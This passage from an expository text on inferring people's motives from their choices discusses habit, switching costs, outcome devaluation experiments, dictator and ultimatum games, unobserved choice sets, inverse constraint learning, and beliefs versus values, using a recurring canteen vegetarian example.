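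Pakes and colleagues turned this reasoning into inequalities that hold whatever each person's tastes are, provided that those tastes stay the same over the years compared and that other random influences follow the same distribution each year. In the 2025 revision of the study, the estimated cost of switching is between $102 and $186 a year, and statistical uncertainty raises the upper limit to $450. Standard methods applied to the same program gave $989 to $1,527, but they treated much of people's attachment to their plans as inertia.

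The new range is not settled. A version with stronger assumptions about the random influences gave $591, and one that relied only on people's first choice in the program gave a minimum of $600, which contradicts the main result. Pakes and colleagues think this last version had too little data to be informative. They also don't claim to know what the switching cost consists of. The direction of the change still matters for judging motives, because an observer who allows for only a few broad types of taste will tend to mistake people's attachment to something unmeasured for habit. For example, the canteen worker who keeps choosing lentils may look habitual only because nobody recorded how she feels about animals.

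### A strike that changed some routes

On February 5 and 6, 2014, a strike closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before, during and after the strike. Of these commuters, 6,946 had made exactly the same morning journey on all ten working days before it. Those who changed their journey during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the others in this group to be making a different journey from their original one on the last working day of the record, a week after normal service resumed.

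That figure depends on who counts as forced. It treats anyone who took another route during the strike as forced, but some of them may have had their own reasons that outlasted the strike, such as a temporary job at another site. The difference is 2.6 points if the forced group includes only commuters whose usual entry or exit station closed. Larcom and colleagues think this is too low, because the comparison group then includes people who had to change route when a station in the middle of their journey closed. With definitions based on travel time, the difference was between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

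The strike may have broken these commuters' habit of taking a poor route, or it may have shown them a better route they hadn't known about. Larcom and colleagues found evidence that they hadn't known. The Underground map distorts distances, and the strike had more lasting effects on people who lived where the distortion was greater. People whose usual line was slow were also more likely to change, at least under some definitions. The strike is unlikely to have created a new habit, since it lasted only two days.

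But ignorance doesn't explain why the commuters had never tried another route. Larcom and colleagues estimate that those forced to explore saved about 20 seconds per journey on average. They value this at roughly £380 over four years, and doubt that a single day's experiment could cost anyone that much. The total saving is only about ten hours, so the estimate depends on survey research that values commuting time very highly. In the published version, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2017) say more cautiously that search costs *alone* are unlikely to explain the behavior. Habit and ignorance may well have worked together, with the routine keeping commuters from discovering the faster route that would have made them abandon it. Telling a random half of them about that route, without making anyone take it, would help to separate the two, because those who had only lacked information would switch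 and those held by habit would not.

Most commuters went back to their old route, whereas nine in ten workers in the habit office would have stuck with whatever the strike had pushed them into. The commuters may still have had habits, because what workers do in the habit office depends only on very recent choices. In one of Heckman's illustrations, each person draws balls from an urn, and drawing a red ball adds more red ones, while drawing a black ball adds nothing. Suppose the office worker's lunches are drawn from a similar urn, but drawing either color adds more of that color. The urn starts with one green ball for vegetarian food and one red ball for meat, and each lunch adds one ball of its color. After 1,000 lunches, 900 of them vegetarian, the chance of a green ball is 89.9%. One forced meat lunch lowers it to 89.8%. She would return to vegetarian food the next day as reliably as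 someone who cared about animals, even though her choice depends only on her past lunches.

State dependence also covers more than habit, because a past choice can affect a present one by changing what a person values. Eating lentils for a year might teach someone to love them, and volunteering at an animal shelter might make someone care about animals. Aristotle thought that people acquire virtues in this way. Interrupting the behavior can show that past choices affect present ones, but it takes another test to show whether the person now acts for a reason.

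### When the reward loses its worth

Psychologists use a procedure called *outcome devaluation* to test whether rats are acting from habit. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then makes the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rats eat them until they are full or by making the rats ill after they eat some. When the rats return to the lever, it no longer delivers pellets, so they can't learn from new rewards during the test. Moderately trained rats press less than before, which suggests they had been pressing to get the pellets. After very long training, rats keep pressing for food they no longer want, and researchers call this persistence a habit.

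This is close to the ordinary meaning of habit. The office worker who learns about the caged hens but, to her dismay, keeps taking her vegetarian dish is like the overtrained rat.

Producing the same result in people has proved difficult. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe five failed attempts in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. In one, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practiced twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would reach it. The students' responses to the warning for that wrist fell by 74%, while those for the other wrist hardly changed. Longer practice did not make them significantly more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal. An experiment with unpleasant noises, in which the best-trained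 group practiced 96 times with each signal, had a similar result.

Two of the attempts repeated a 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, which had 31 participants and was the only earlier study to find an effect of long training in people. Volunteers pressed keys to earn snacks for either one day or three, then ate one of the snacks until they had had enough. In one repetition, the three-day group averaged more than 11,000 key presses and the one-day group about 2,100. Both groups then pressed less for the snack they were tired of, by similar amounts. But the three-day group reported pressing with less conscious thought, so an action can come to feel automatic while still depending on what it achieves.

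In two further repetitions by other researchers, most people in both groups kept pressing about as much as before for the snack that should have lost its value. Those researchers concluded that many people form habits within a single day, which would explain why more training makes no difference. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer another explanation. A person who is full of chocolate now may want some for later, so continuing to press the key can be a sensible way to get it. They replaced the snacks with money and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. In a sample of 107 students, habit-like behavior became much rarer, and it was most common among those for whom the change in value had not fully worked, including some who had misunderstood it. They found the same connection when they reanalyzed data from the two studies in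 which most people had kept pressing. Three days of training again had no more effect than one.

If the office worker keeps choosing lentils in the canteen after they have lost their moral point, she may be acting from habit, but she may also like the taste or be watching her cholesterol. An observer could easily mistake these other reasons for habit. The test can show habit only if it removes every reason she has for the choice and she notices they are gone.

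Tests that change how an action affects the chance of a reward, rather than spoiling the reward itself, can also fail to detect habits. In 2025, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reported three experiments in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely and later made it less likely. People with three days of training slowed down as much as people with less training.

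These failures do not show that people lack habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), which reports success with a new task, points out that everyday habits take weeks or months to form, in settings quite unlike a laboratory. De Wit and colleagues add that rats, too, remain sensitive to the value of a reward if they learn with a choice of two responses, which most of the human tasks offer. A canteen with two dishes offers the same kind of choice. Or people may form habits in the laboratory but suppress them when they have time to think.

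In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (Oh and Collins, 2025), participants learned which keys moved a figure through a small maze, practicing for either 200 or 600 trials. They then learned a second version in which two of the keys had swapped roles. In the final test, the two versions alternated, and participants had three seconds to correct themselves. Those who had practiced longer slipped back to the old key roles more often between about 0.5 and 1.5 seconds into that window, but the difference had largely gone by the last second. Habit seems to have produced an early impulse that participants overruled if they had time. An observer who saw only their final choices would miss that impulse.

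### Is generosity a reflex?

If habits show up in quick responses, hurrying people might reveal whether they are generous by habit. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak tested this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012). In their game, four strangers each decide how much of a sum to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so when a player puts in a dollar, that player gets only 50 cents back and the other three get 50 cents each. Players who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than players who had to wait at least that long. Rand and colleagues proposed that people acquire a habit of cooperating because it usually benefits them in daily life, and that they bring this habit into the laboratory but follow it less once they have thought a little.

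In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues published a joint replication by 21 laboratories. About 66% of the hurried players missed the deadline. When the researchers left out everyone who broke the time rules, as the original study had done, hurried players contributed 10.4 percentage points more than those who waited. When they kept everyone, hurried players contributed 0.4 points less. In the original data, hurried players contributed 15.3 points more with those exclusions and 8.6 points more without them.

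Excluding players who miss the deadline can create such a gap even if time pressure has no effect. Suppose a third of players decide quickly and contribute 70% of their money, while the rest are slower and contribute 55%. The average is 60% under any time rule. If the researchers then keep only the quick third of the hurried group but everyone in the waiting group, they will compare 70% with 60%. Keeping everyone avoids this bias but dilutes any real effect, because players who ignore the deadline aren't really hurrying. Even so, a true effect of ten points among the third who met the deadline should have raised the whole group's average by about three points, and the average did not rise.

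Later work has not restored support for the idea that intuition makes people more cooperative. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants, including studies that distracted or tired people instead of hurrying them. They found that intuition had a small positive effect on cooperation, but this result depended entirely on six experiments that had told people to rely on their emotions. Such an instruction may reduce reflection, but it can also suggest what the experimenter wants to see.

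Some researchers timed people's choices without hurrying them and inferred that the faster choices were more intuitive. Ian Krajbich, Björn Bartling, Todd Hare and Ernst Fehr objected to this inference in *Rethinking Fast and Slow Based on a Critique of Reaction-Time Reverse Inference* (2015). People choose faster the more strongly they prefer one option. Generous choices will therefore be faster on average if generous people have the stronger preferences, and slower if selfish people do. Krajbich and colleagues made the link between speed and selfishness appear, vanish or reverse by changing the terms of the choice. Once they allowed for strength of preference, neither kind of choice was systematically faster.

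A standard model of quick decisions shows how this works. Evidence for and against an option builds up noisily in the person's mind until it reaches a threshold a on one side or the other. With v for the strength of the preference and the noise set to 1, the chance of choosing the preferred option and the average time taken are

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

T = (a / v) tanh(av)

With a = 1, someone who is indifferent takes 1 unit of time on average, while someone who chooses their preferred option 90% of the time takes 0.73. For any one person, the model predicts the same average time whichever option they choose. Suppose half the players contribute 90% of the time and the other half are indifferent. Contributions will then take 0.83 units on average and refusals 0.95. Every player in this example decides in the same way, but an observer might conclude from these averages that people are generous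 by reflex and become selfish when they think.

Even a real difference in speed would not establish the motive. Someone who has cared about others for years may help them without hesitation, and someone who gives only for applause may have learned to do it just as fast. Researchers can learn more by changing what a gift accomplishes, much as outcome devaluation changes the value of a rat's food pellets, and seeing whether the giving changes too.

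Andreoni and Miller's token game varied what each token was worth. A subject who always equalized the payoffs gave away 30 of 40 tokens when a token was worth three points kept and one point given, but only 10 when the values were reversed. Someone who gave away half the tokens by reflex would have given 20 both times. The subjects who equalized payoffs may still have been following a habit of fair division, but they were paying attention to what the other person received.

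## Separating values from constraints

Tests for habit assume that the observer knows what the person could have chosen. In the canteen, the colleague sees which dish the office worker takes but not what was on the counter. Suppose the meat has sold out on 80% of days by the time she arrives. She is indifferent between the dishes, so on the other days she takes each half the time. She then eats vegetarian food on 80% + 10% = 90% of days. A colleague who assumes that both dishes were always available will infer from the softmax rule that she values the vegetarian dish 2.2 more than the meat, although she values them equally.

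If the meat has sold out on a share q of days and she eats vegetarian food on a share s, then on days with a real choice she takes the vegetarian dish with probability

p = (s − q) / (1 − q)

If s is 90%, p is 80% when the meat sells out on half of days, 50% when it sells out on 80% of days, and only 17% when it sells out on 88% of days, which would mean she strongly prefers meat. A small error in estimating how often the meat sells out can therefore reverse the inferred preference. A record of which days had meat would remove this uncertainty, as long as the meat ran out for reasons unrelated to her tastes. If liver is the only meat that lasts until she arrives, her choices on those days show only her preference about liver, not about meat in general.

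### Sold out, overlooked or too costly

The meat may be *unavailable* because it has sold out. It may be available but never *considered*, perhaps because the counter is behind a pillar. Or she may know about the meat and be able to get it but find it *too much trouble*, because of the queue, for example. The colleague can learn something about what she wants only in the last case. If she skips the meat to avoid a five-minute queue, she wants it less than she wants those five minutes.

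The table shows the share of days on which each of four women takes the meat. One prefers the vegetarian dish, and the other three like both dishes equally. For one of these three, the meat has sold out on 80% of days. Another notices the meat on only 20% of days, but on 40% if the vegetarian dish goes up by a dollar. The last would have to queue for the meat, which bothers her as much as paying $2.20. For each woman, a dollar is worth one unit of the noise in her choices.

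| Change in the canteen | Prefers the vegetarian dish | Meat usually sold out | Rarely notices the meat | Dislikes the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Meat $1 cheaper | 23% | 15% | 15% | 23% |
| Vegetarian dish $1 dearer | 23% | 15% | 29% | 23% |
| Meat $5 cheaper | 94% | 20% | 20% | 94% |
| Meat always in stock | 10% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Someone points out the meat every day | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
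| No queue for the meat | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |

A large discount on meat shows whether it is among a diner's options, because she can't buy a dish at any price if it isn't there or she doesn't see it. But price changes don't distinguish a dislike of the queue for meat from a preference for vegetarian food. To tell them apart, the canteen has to remove the queue. The same applies to other hidden deterrents, such as colleagues' disapproval of anyone who orders meat.

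### Penalties and principles

A large enough penalty looks just like a constraint. Someone who likes both dishes equally, but incurs a penalty of C for taking the meat, takes it with probability 1 / (1 + exp(C)). If C is 10, that is about once in 22,000 lunches, or once in 88 years at 250 lunches a year. With any realistic record, an observer couldn't tell whether the person was avoiding the meat or the meat was locked in a fridge.

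Paying her to eat meat could show whether a value or a constraint is stopping her. A payment worth 10 units would cancel the penalty she puts on eating meat, and she would then eat it half the time, but no payment to her would open a locked fridge. The payment has to be close to the size of the penalty, though, because with one worth 3 units she would still eat meat only about once in four years.

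Some people would refuse meat at any price because they think it wrong to eat animals. The philosopher Robert Nozick called such moral rules *side constraints*, meaning limits on what a person may do rather than goals to weigh against others. No payment would get a woman with this rule to eat meat, just as none would if the meat were locked in a fridge. But if someone unlocks the fridge, she still chooses lentils. An observer who treats every choice that doesn't respond to price as externally constrained will therefore overlook the firmest moral commitments.

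### Inferring an unseen menu

Economists rarely have stock records, so they look for signs of missing options in the choices themselves. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that removing an option a person ignores doesn't change which other options they consider. So if someone chooses x, but chooses something else once y is removed, they must have been considering y. Since they chose x anyway, they prefer x to y.

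In one example, a shopper visits only the first aisle of a supermarket, which has room for two of four products. When everything is in stock, the aisle holds y and z, and she buys z. When y sells out, the shop moves x into the gap, and she buys x. When z sells out too, t takes its place, and she buys t. Her first purchase shows that she prefers z to y, and her second that she prefers x to z, so she prefers x to y. Yet she never buys x while y is in stock, because y always takes the space that x would need. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, which relies on what a person never chooses, would therefore wrongly rate y as better for her than x.

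This method works only if removing an option changes the choice. If the office worker always takes the vegetarian dish when there is one, removing the meat changes nothing, so her choices don't show whether she rejected it or never noticed it. Masatlioglu and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly consistent choices leave this question open. This seriously limits the method's use in studying moral motivation, because people with firm principles are often consistent in this way. The method also assumes that a person always makes the same choice from the same menu, so a change of mood could look like evidence about attention.

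Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, use changes in price instead. In standard models, someone who considers every option responds equally to a dollar off one dish and a dollar on the other. But someone who takes her usual dish without looking around may start to look when its price rises. She will then respond more to the price of her usual dish than to the price of the alternative. If μ is the probability that she considers the alternatives, s₀ and p₀ are the share and price of her usual dish, and sⱼ and pⱼ are those of an alternative, then

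∂ log μ / ∂p₀ = (1 / sⱼ) × (∂sⱼ / ∂p₀ − ∂s₀ / ∂pⱼ)

The right side is zero for someone who always looks. In the table, the woman who rarely notices the meat takes it on 29% of days when the vegetarian dish costs a dollar more, but on only 15% of days when the meat costs a dollar less. The price rise must therefore have doubled her attention. The observer needs a further assumption, such as that a high enough price makes everyone look, to tell whether her attention rose from 20% to 40% or from 40% to 80%.

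The test cannot detect meat that sells out at random, because both price changes then have the same effect. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl note that this is true whenever consideration doesn't depend on the products' features. They also warn that unequal responses could have causes other than inattention. For example, a diner who resents price rises more than she welcomes discounts would look inattentive even if she always studied the whole menu.

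In a test of the method, 149 Yale students each made 50 choices from random subsets of the same ten bookstore goods, at random prices. Expensive goods appeared more often, so a model that assumed all ten goods were always on offer underestimated how much the students minded high prices. It estimated that an extra dollar lowered a good's value by 0.054, compared with 0.173 for a model that used data on which goods were shown. Without that data, the new method gave 0.196 or 0.157, depending on the estimation technique.

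They then studied older Americans' choices of drug insurance, where about 94% of people kept the previous year's plan. If everyone had compared all the plans, that rate would imply a switching cost of $1,224. Allowing for inattention reduced the estimate to $287 and implied that only 15% of people considered any plan but their own. Unmeasured inattention can therefore inflate estimates of switching costs, just as unmeasured tastes did in the insurance program that Pakes and colleagues studied.

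Telling people about their options is a less neutral test than it seems, because it can also draw their attention to things they already know. *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference* (Conlon, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants gave much more attention to a desirable feature after the experimenter told them its value, even if they already knew it. If a colleague keeps pointing out the meat, the office worker may take it more often because it is on her mind, not because she had overlooked it.

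In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021) assume less about how people get their menus, so their method gives a range of answers rather than one. Their main assumption is that everyone chooses from at least some minimum number of options, since preferences can't be inferred from a menu of one. They also show how to adapt the method when the analyst knows only a limit on how common such menus are.

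In the canteen, the cook might be sure that the meat sells out on at most 80% of days. If this limit applies both to days when the office worker wants meat and to days when she doesn't, she must prefer the vegetarian dish on at least half of all days. But if cold weather makes everyone want stew, the meat might run out mainly when she wants it. She might then prefer the vegetarian dish on as few as 10% of days, and the record would look the same.

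Barseghyan and colleagues studied 111,890 American households choosing among five deductibles, from $100 to $1,000. A deductible is the part of a car repair bill that the household pays itself. Earlier studies of such choices assumed that people compared every amount, and tended to find them implausibly afraid of risk. In one study, of Israeli drivers, someone with the average level of risk aversion would pay $267 more than the expected loss to avoid a 10% chance of losing $1,000. For the American households, the corresponding figure could be anywhere from $62 to $307 if each household considered at least three of the five amounts.

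The model can explain the observed choices only if more than three quarters of the households chose from fewer than five deductible amounts. A sales agent may have quoted only some of the amounts, or a household may have dismissed the $1,000 deductible because it couldn't have paid that much after a crash. The method doesn't distinguish between these reasons, but it shows that a limited set of options can make people seem more afraid of risk than they are.

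### When a machine assumes the wrong menu

In machine learning, *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) named the mistake of assuming the wrong set of options. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one he notices. A robot that thinks he also saw the cheaper, larger bag concludes that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. This is one case of a broader problem, misspecified models of people, which Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans described in 2017.

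Freedman and colleagues simulated people crossing grids with patches of lava, and learners that were wrong about which routes a person could choose. The median loss was zero, so the mistake often did no harm. When the learner included all the person's real routes but also included routes the person could not take, one of them better than any real one, the average loss was 0.23. It rose to 2.06 when the learner also left out some real routes. In one case the loss was 24.7, although reaching the goal was worth only 2.

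The largest losses occurred when the person had picked the best of several bad options and the learner thought she had picked the worst of several good ones. Suppose the office worker arrives late and finds only beef stew and a chicken soup with a few scraps of meat. She takes the soup because it contains less meat. Her colleague thinks she chose from the soup, lentils and a salad, so he will conclude that she wanted meat, when she was trying to avoid it.

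Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too many options may be safer than assuming too few, because it makes this reversal less likely. But in the canteen, the false preference came from assuming that meat was available when it wasn't. Their simulations also mostly drew the menus at random, whereas real menus have causes, some of which also affect what people want.

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, also called inverse constraint learning, is meant to infer directly which options were unavailable to a person. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines the task as finding the constraint that explains a person's behavior when their reward is already known. For example, if a driver wants only to get home quickly but passes up the shorter route, something probably blocks it.

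Several sets of constraints can explain the same behavior. The driver's detour might be due to a closed bridge, a closed road leading to it, or both. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), methods therefore look for the smallest set of constraints that makes the behavior most likely. That search is intractable, so programs can use greedy shortcuts. Assuming that the smallest set is the right one is useful, but the driver's behavior doesn't show that the assumption is true.

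The assumption that the reward is known is a bigger problem for anyone studying motives, because the reward is what they want to find out. The driver may not be in a hurry and may just like the view on the longer route. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that inferring some kinds of constraint from a single task is equivalent to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In those cases, the method gives no separate way to tell a constraint from a penalty.

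Comparing people with different aims can help separate values from constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups people by their apparent preferences while inferring the constraints they all share. If even the keenest meat eaters in an office eat lentils on Fridays, the canteen probably has no meat that day. But such a method could mistake a shared value for a constraint. For example, if everyone in the office leaves the tip jar alone because they think stealing is wrong, they behave just as they would if the jar were locked.

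Qadri and colleagues show that the inferred constraint may also differ from the real one. In their example, a driver crosses a forest without hitting any trees. Even with ideal data, the learner recovers a larger set than the trees' locations, made up of the situations in which a crash has become unavoidable, such as being too close to a tree at too high a speed. This set depends on the car, so a car with better brakes could safely enter some situations the learner marked as forbidden. A moral example would be a recovering alcoholic who never enters bars because he knows he would drink there. An observer might infer a rule against bars, but the man could happily meet friends in one that served no alcohol.

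A learner that doesn't model constraints can mistake their effects for preferences if its reward function is flexible enough. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn of this in their review of travel models, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*. A learner that doesn't know a road is closed can fit the traffic perfectly by concluding that drivers dislike the road, and will then predict that they'll avoid it after it reopens. According to Tran and colleagues, exposing this mistake requires either a real intervention, such as reopening the road, or artificial data for which researchers know the true values. They found little evidence from interventions in transportation research.

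### Adding an option to take

The available options can affect how generous people look, even when the observer knows all of them. In a standard dictator game, the dictator can give money to the other player but can't take any. John List tested the effect of this limit in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007). Both players started with $5, and the dictator received another $5 to keep or share. In other versions, the dictator could also take some or all of the other player's money.

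| What the dictator could do | Gave something | Neither gave nor took | Took something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | 29% | Not possible |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% | Less than 30% | More than 60% |

In the last version, more than 40% of dictators took all $5. Nicholas Bardsley's *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?* (2008) also found that letting people take their partner's money could reverse their apparent generosity.

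A game that lets players give money but not take it can make indifference look like kindness. Someone who picks an amount between $0 and $5 at random will give $2.50 on average, without caring about the other player at all. If the range also includes taking up to $5, the same person will give $0 on average.

The new option also changed how people used the old ones, so that explanation is incomplete. The usual utility functions, in which each extra dollar matters less the more a player already has, imply that anyone who gave when they could have kept everything should not want to take. The share of givers should therefore have stayed at 71% in every version. Instead, it fell by 36 percentage points when dictators could take a dollar, a drop of about three times the standard error for groups of 24 and 46 dictators.

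A stricter test allows people to rank the possible payoffs in any order. Whatever their ranking, adding an option can only draw people away from the existing ones, yet the share who neither gave nor took rose from 29% to 45%. This increase has a standard error of about 12 points, so on its own it is only suggestive.

Bardsley considers two explanations. People may give in the standard game because the experiment seems to call for it, which would make their generosity partly an artefact of the laboratory. Or the value of an option may depend on the other options available. Keeping the extra $5 is the meanest thing a dictator can do in the standard game, but it shows restraint if the dictator could also have taken the other player's money. In either case, utility functions estimated from one set of options, such as those that fit Andreoni and Miller's subjects, may not predict how the same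 people would behave with another set.

List ran one more version, in which dictators could take up to $5 but both players had worked for their money. Only 28% took anything, and about two thirds neither gave nor took. If dictators in the earlier version had simply wanted as much money as possible, dictators in this one should have taken just as much. Many people apparently respect what others have earned, a moral concern that a game without an option to take can't reveal. To infer how much someone cares about others, an observer therefore needs to see them choose from several sets of options, including some that allow them to do harm, and to know how each person got the money.

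## Separating values from ignorance

Suppose the canteen adds an unlabeled sausage to the menu, and the office worker eats it. She thinks there is a 10% chance that it contains meat. Her enjoyment of the sausage is worth 1 to her, but if it contains meat, her moral objection to eating it lowers that value by c. If she weighs each outcome by its probability, eating the sausage is worth 1 − 0.1c to her, and going without is worth 0.

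Her colleague can infer only that 0.1c is less than 1, so c is below 10. She might mind eating meat nine times as much as she enjoys a sausage. But the cook has told him that the sausage is pork, and he assumes she knows it too. He therefore thinks eating it is worth 1 − c to her, concludes that c is below 1, and decides that she cares less about animals than about a sausage.

Her choice depends on pc, the product of her belief p (the probability she gives to the sausage being meat) and her value c, so watching her for longer doesn't separate the two. With some noise in her choices, the log-odds that she eats the sausage are 1 − pc. If she eats it on half of all days, pc must be 1, which fits a woman with p = 10% and c = 10, one with p = 50% and c = 2, and one with p = 100% and c = 1. If all three learned that it was pork, the first would eat it about once in 8,000 days, the second on 27%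 of days, and the third still on half.

### Generous or merely cautious

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that choices alone cannot separate preferences from expectations, using the ultimatum game as an example. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half. Experimental economists took this as evidence that people prefer fairness, but a selfish proposer may also offer half for fear that a lower offer would be refused.

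Manski imagines proposers with two possible aims and three possible beliefs about how the chance of acceptance grows with the offer. The selfish ones maximize their own expected payoff. The fair ones maximize the expected product of the two payoffs, which gives both players equal weight. With $100 to divide, they make these offers:

| The proposer's belief about acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
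|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of half | $25 | $50 |
| Rises from 0% for nothing to 100% for half, slowly at first | $50 | $50 |
| Rises steadily from 0% for nothing to 100% for the whole sum | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six types offer half. If an observer also knew the proposer's belief, an offer of half would show that a proposer with the first belief was fair and that one with the third was selfish. For a proposer with the second belief, the offer wouldn't show which, so even perfect knowledge of someone's beliefs doesn't always reveal their motive. The dictator game avoids this difficulty because the other player can't refuse.

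A wrong assumption about beliefs can also make people look indifferent to something they care about. In Manski's example, able students gain more from college, but students don't take their ability into account when they forecast their earnings. Able students will then be no keener to enroll than others. A researcher who assumes that they know how much more they would gain may conclude that young people don't care about the financial return. Similarly, if half the canteen's sausages contained meat and nobody could tell which, diners would eat both kinds equally often. An observer who could tell them apart might conclude that no one minded eating meat.

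### Assuming that people are right

Economists usually fill in unknown beliefs by assuming rational expectations, as with the coffee vouchers. Rawat and Rust call this "a strong identifying assumption". In a problem with ten situations and two possible acts, describing what someone believes each act leads to takes 180 independent numbers, but their behavior supplies only ten. Assuming rational expectations lets the learner replace all 180 with frequencies measured in the world.

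If half of the canteen's sausages contain meat, the colleague sets p to 50% and concludes that c is below 2 when the office worker eats one. That would be right if the office worker knew the proportion. But she puts the chance at 10%, so her choice shows only that c is below 10, and the colleague's limit is too low by a factor of five.

Manski finds the assumption implausible in many settings because people who form expectations face the same difficulties as the economists who study them. A student can see how much her college-educated cousin earns, but not what he would have earned without college. Labor economists disagree about the answer, so teenagers are unlikely to have it right. Even where people's beliefs are correct given their information, the researcher still has to know what information they have. Two people can both have rational expectations but give different probabilities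 if only one of them has read the sausage's ingredients.

The rational expectations assumption is most reasonable when people make the same choice often, see the result quickly, and their circumstances change little. The office worker would soon notice if the canteen stopped honoring its coffee vouchers. She gets no such feedback about the sausage, because a good imitation tastes the same and she doesn't see what happened to the pig. Many moral consequences fall on people or animals the chooser never sees, so rational expectations is a poor default for questions about moral motivation.

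### Asking people what they expect

Manski proposes asking people for their subjective probabilities and combining the answers with data on their choices. Economists long distrusted such questions, on the principle that one should believe what people do, not what they say. Manski looked for the evidence behind this distrust and found little, much of it from studies in the 1950s and 1960s of vague verbal questions about household finances.

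Percentages are easier to compare than verbal answers, because two people may describe the same chance as "fairly likely" and "not too likely", while 30% means the same to both, at least in principle. In 1966 the economist Thomas Juster found that people's stated probabilities of buying something predicted their purchases better than yes-or-no answers about whether they intended to buy it. Later surveys showed that people answer questions that ask for percentages as willingly as verbal ones, use the whole scale, and usually round to the nearest 5%.

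If the office worker says 10%, her colleague can work out that c is below 10. Rounding makes this limit slightly imprecise, since it would be 13 if she actually believed 7.5%. She may also have no exact probability in mind, in which case Manski suggests asking for a range. If she says "between 5% and 20%", her colleague can be sure only that c is below 20.

People can misreport their beliefs, and a diner caught with a sausage has a reason to say she thought it was soy. Asking her before she chooses helps, but the question may make her wonder for the first time what the sausage is made of. Her answer would then describe a belief she didn't have when she ate the last one.

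### When the goal is known

Observers who already know a person's values can also infer her beliefs from her behavior. If a woman's colleagues know that she is a strict vegetarian and see her cheerfully eat the sausage, they will conclude that she thinks it is meatless.

*Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) studies professional players, whose goal is to win. A server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right, or at the body, and has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, all three directions give the same chance of winning, because otherwise the server would gain by using the best one more often. In records of matches between top players, Anderson and colleagues found that the chances differed. They calculated that Rafael Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5% by choosing directions better, as long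 as Djokovic didn't adapt. Across the ten pairings they studied most closely, the gains ranged from 6 to 20 percentage points.

Anderson and colleagues then asked what a server would have to believe for his choices to make sense. Most servers' choices were close to the best possible given somewhat mistaken beliefs about which serves worked. The researchers therefore attribute the errors mainly to false beliefs, not to an inability to act well on true ones.

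That conclusion depends on how far ahead the model assumes the server plans, even when the goal and the recorded serves stay the same. Nadal won 79% of his service games against Roger Federer. If the model assumes that he was planning only for the current point, his serves imply beliefs under which he would win 81% of those games. If it assumes that he was planning for the whole game, they imply beliefs under which he would win only 64%. Shorter planning horizons usually fitted the data better, but in two of the ten pairings a purely statistical description fitted better than every planning model.

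Researchers also dispute whether the errors exist. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, examined nearly half a million serves and found that men's win rates matched equilibrium remarkably closely. Anderson and colleagues reply that tests of single points miss small mistakes that add up over a game. A server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins 62% of games. Still, their model omits things that a player may know but an analyst doesn't, such as a sore shoulder, and they say only a field experiment could confirm the gains.

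### From known goals to unknown ones

Shah and colleagues' two steps, learning from known goals and then inferring unknown ones, also work for beliefs. Suppose the office worker orders the sausage for a visitor who is a strict vegetarian. She evidently thinks it is meatless, so when she eats one herself, her colleague learns almost nothing about c.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into an algorithm. It assumes that a person acts almost optimally in the world as they imagine it, and looks for the imagined world that best explains their actions across several tasks with known rewards. With only one task, any behavior would fit a person who expects every action to lead straight to the goal. The visitor's lunch presents the same problem, since the office worker may think that everything on the counter is meatless. Seeing what she orders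 for a second visitor, who insists on meat, would help rule that out.

Twelve people played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues later used, and they too crashed often. The algorithm inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then worked out where each player expected a keypress to take the craft and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully much more often, and their agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

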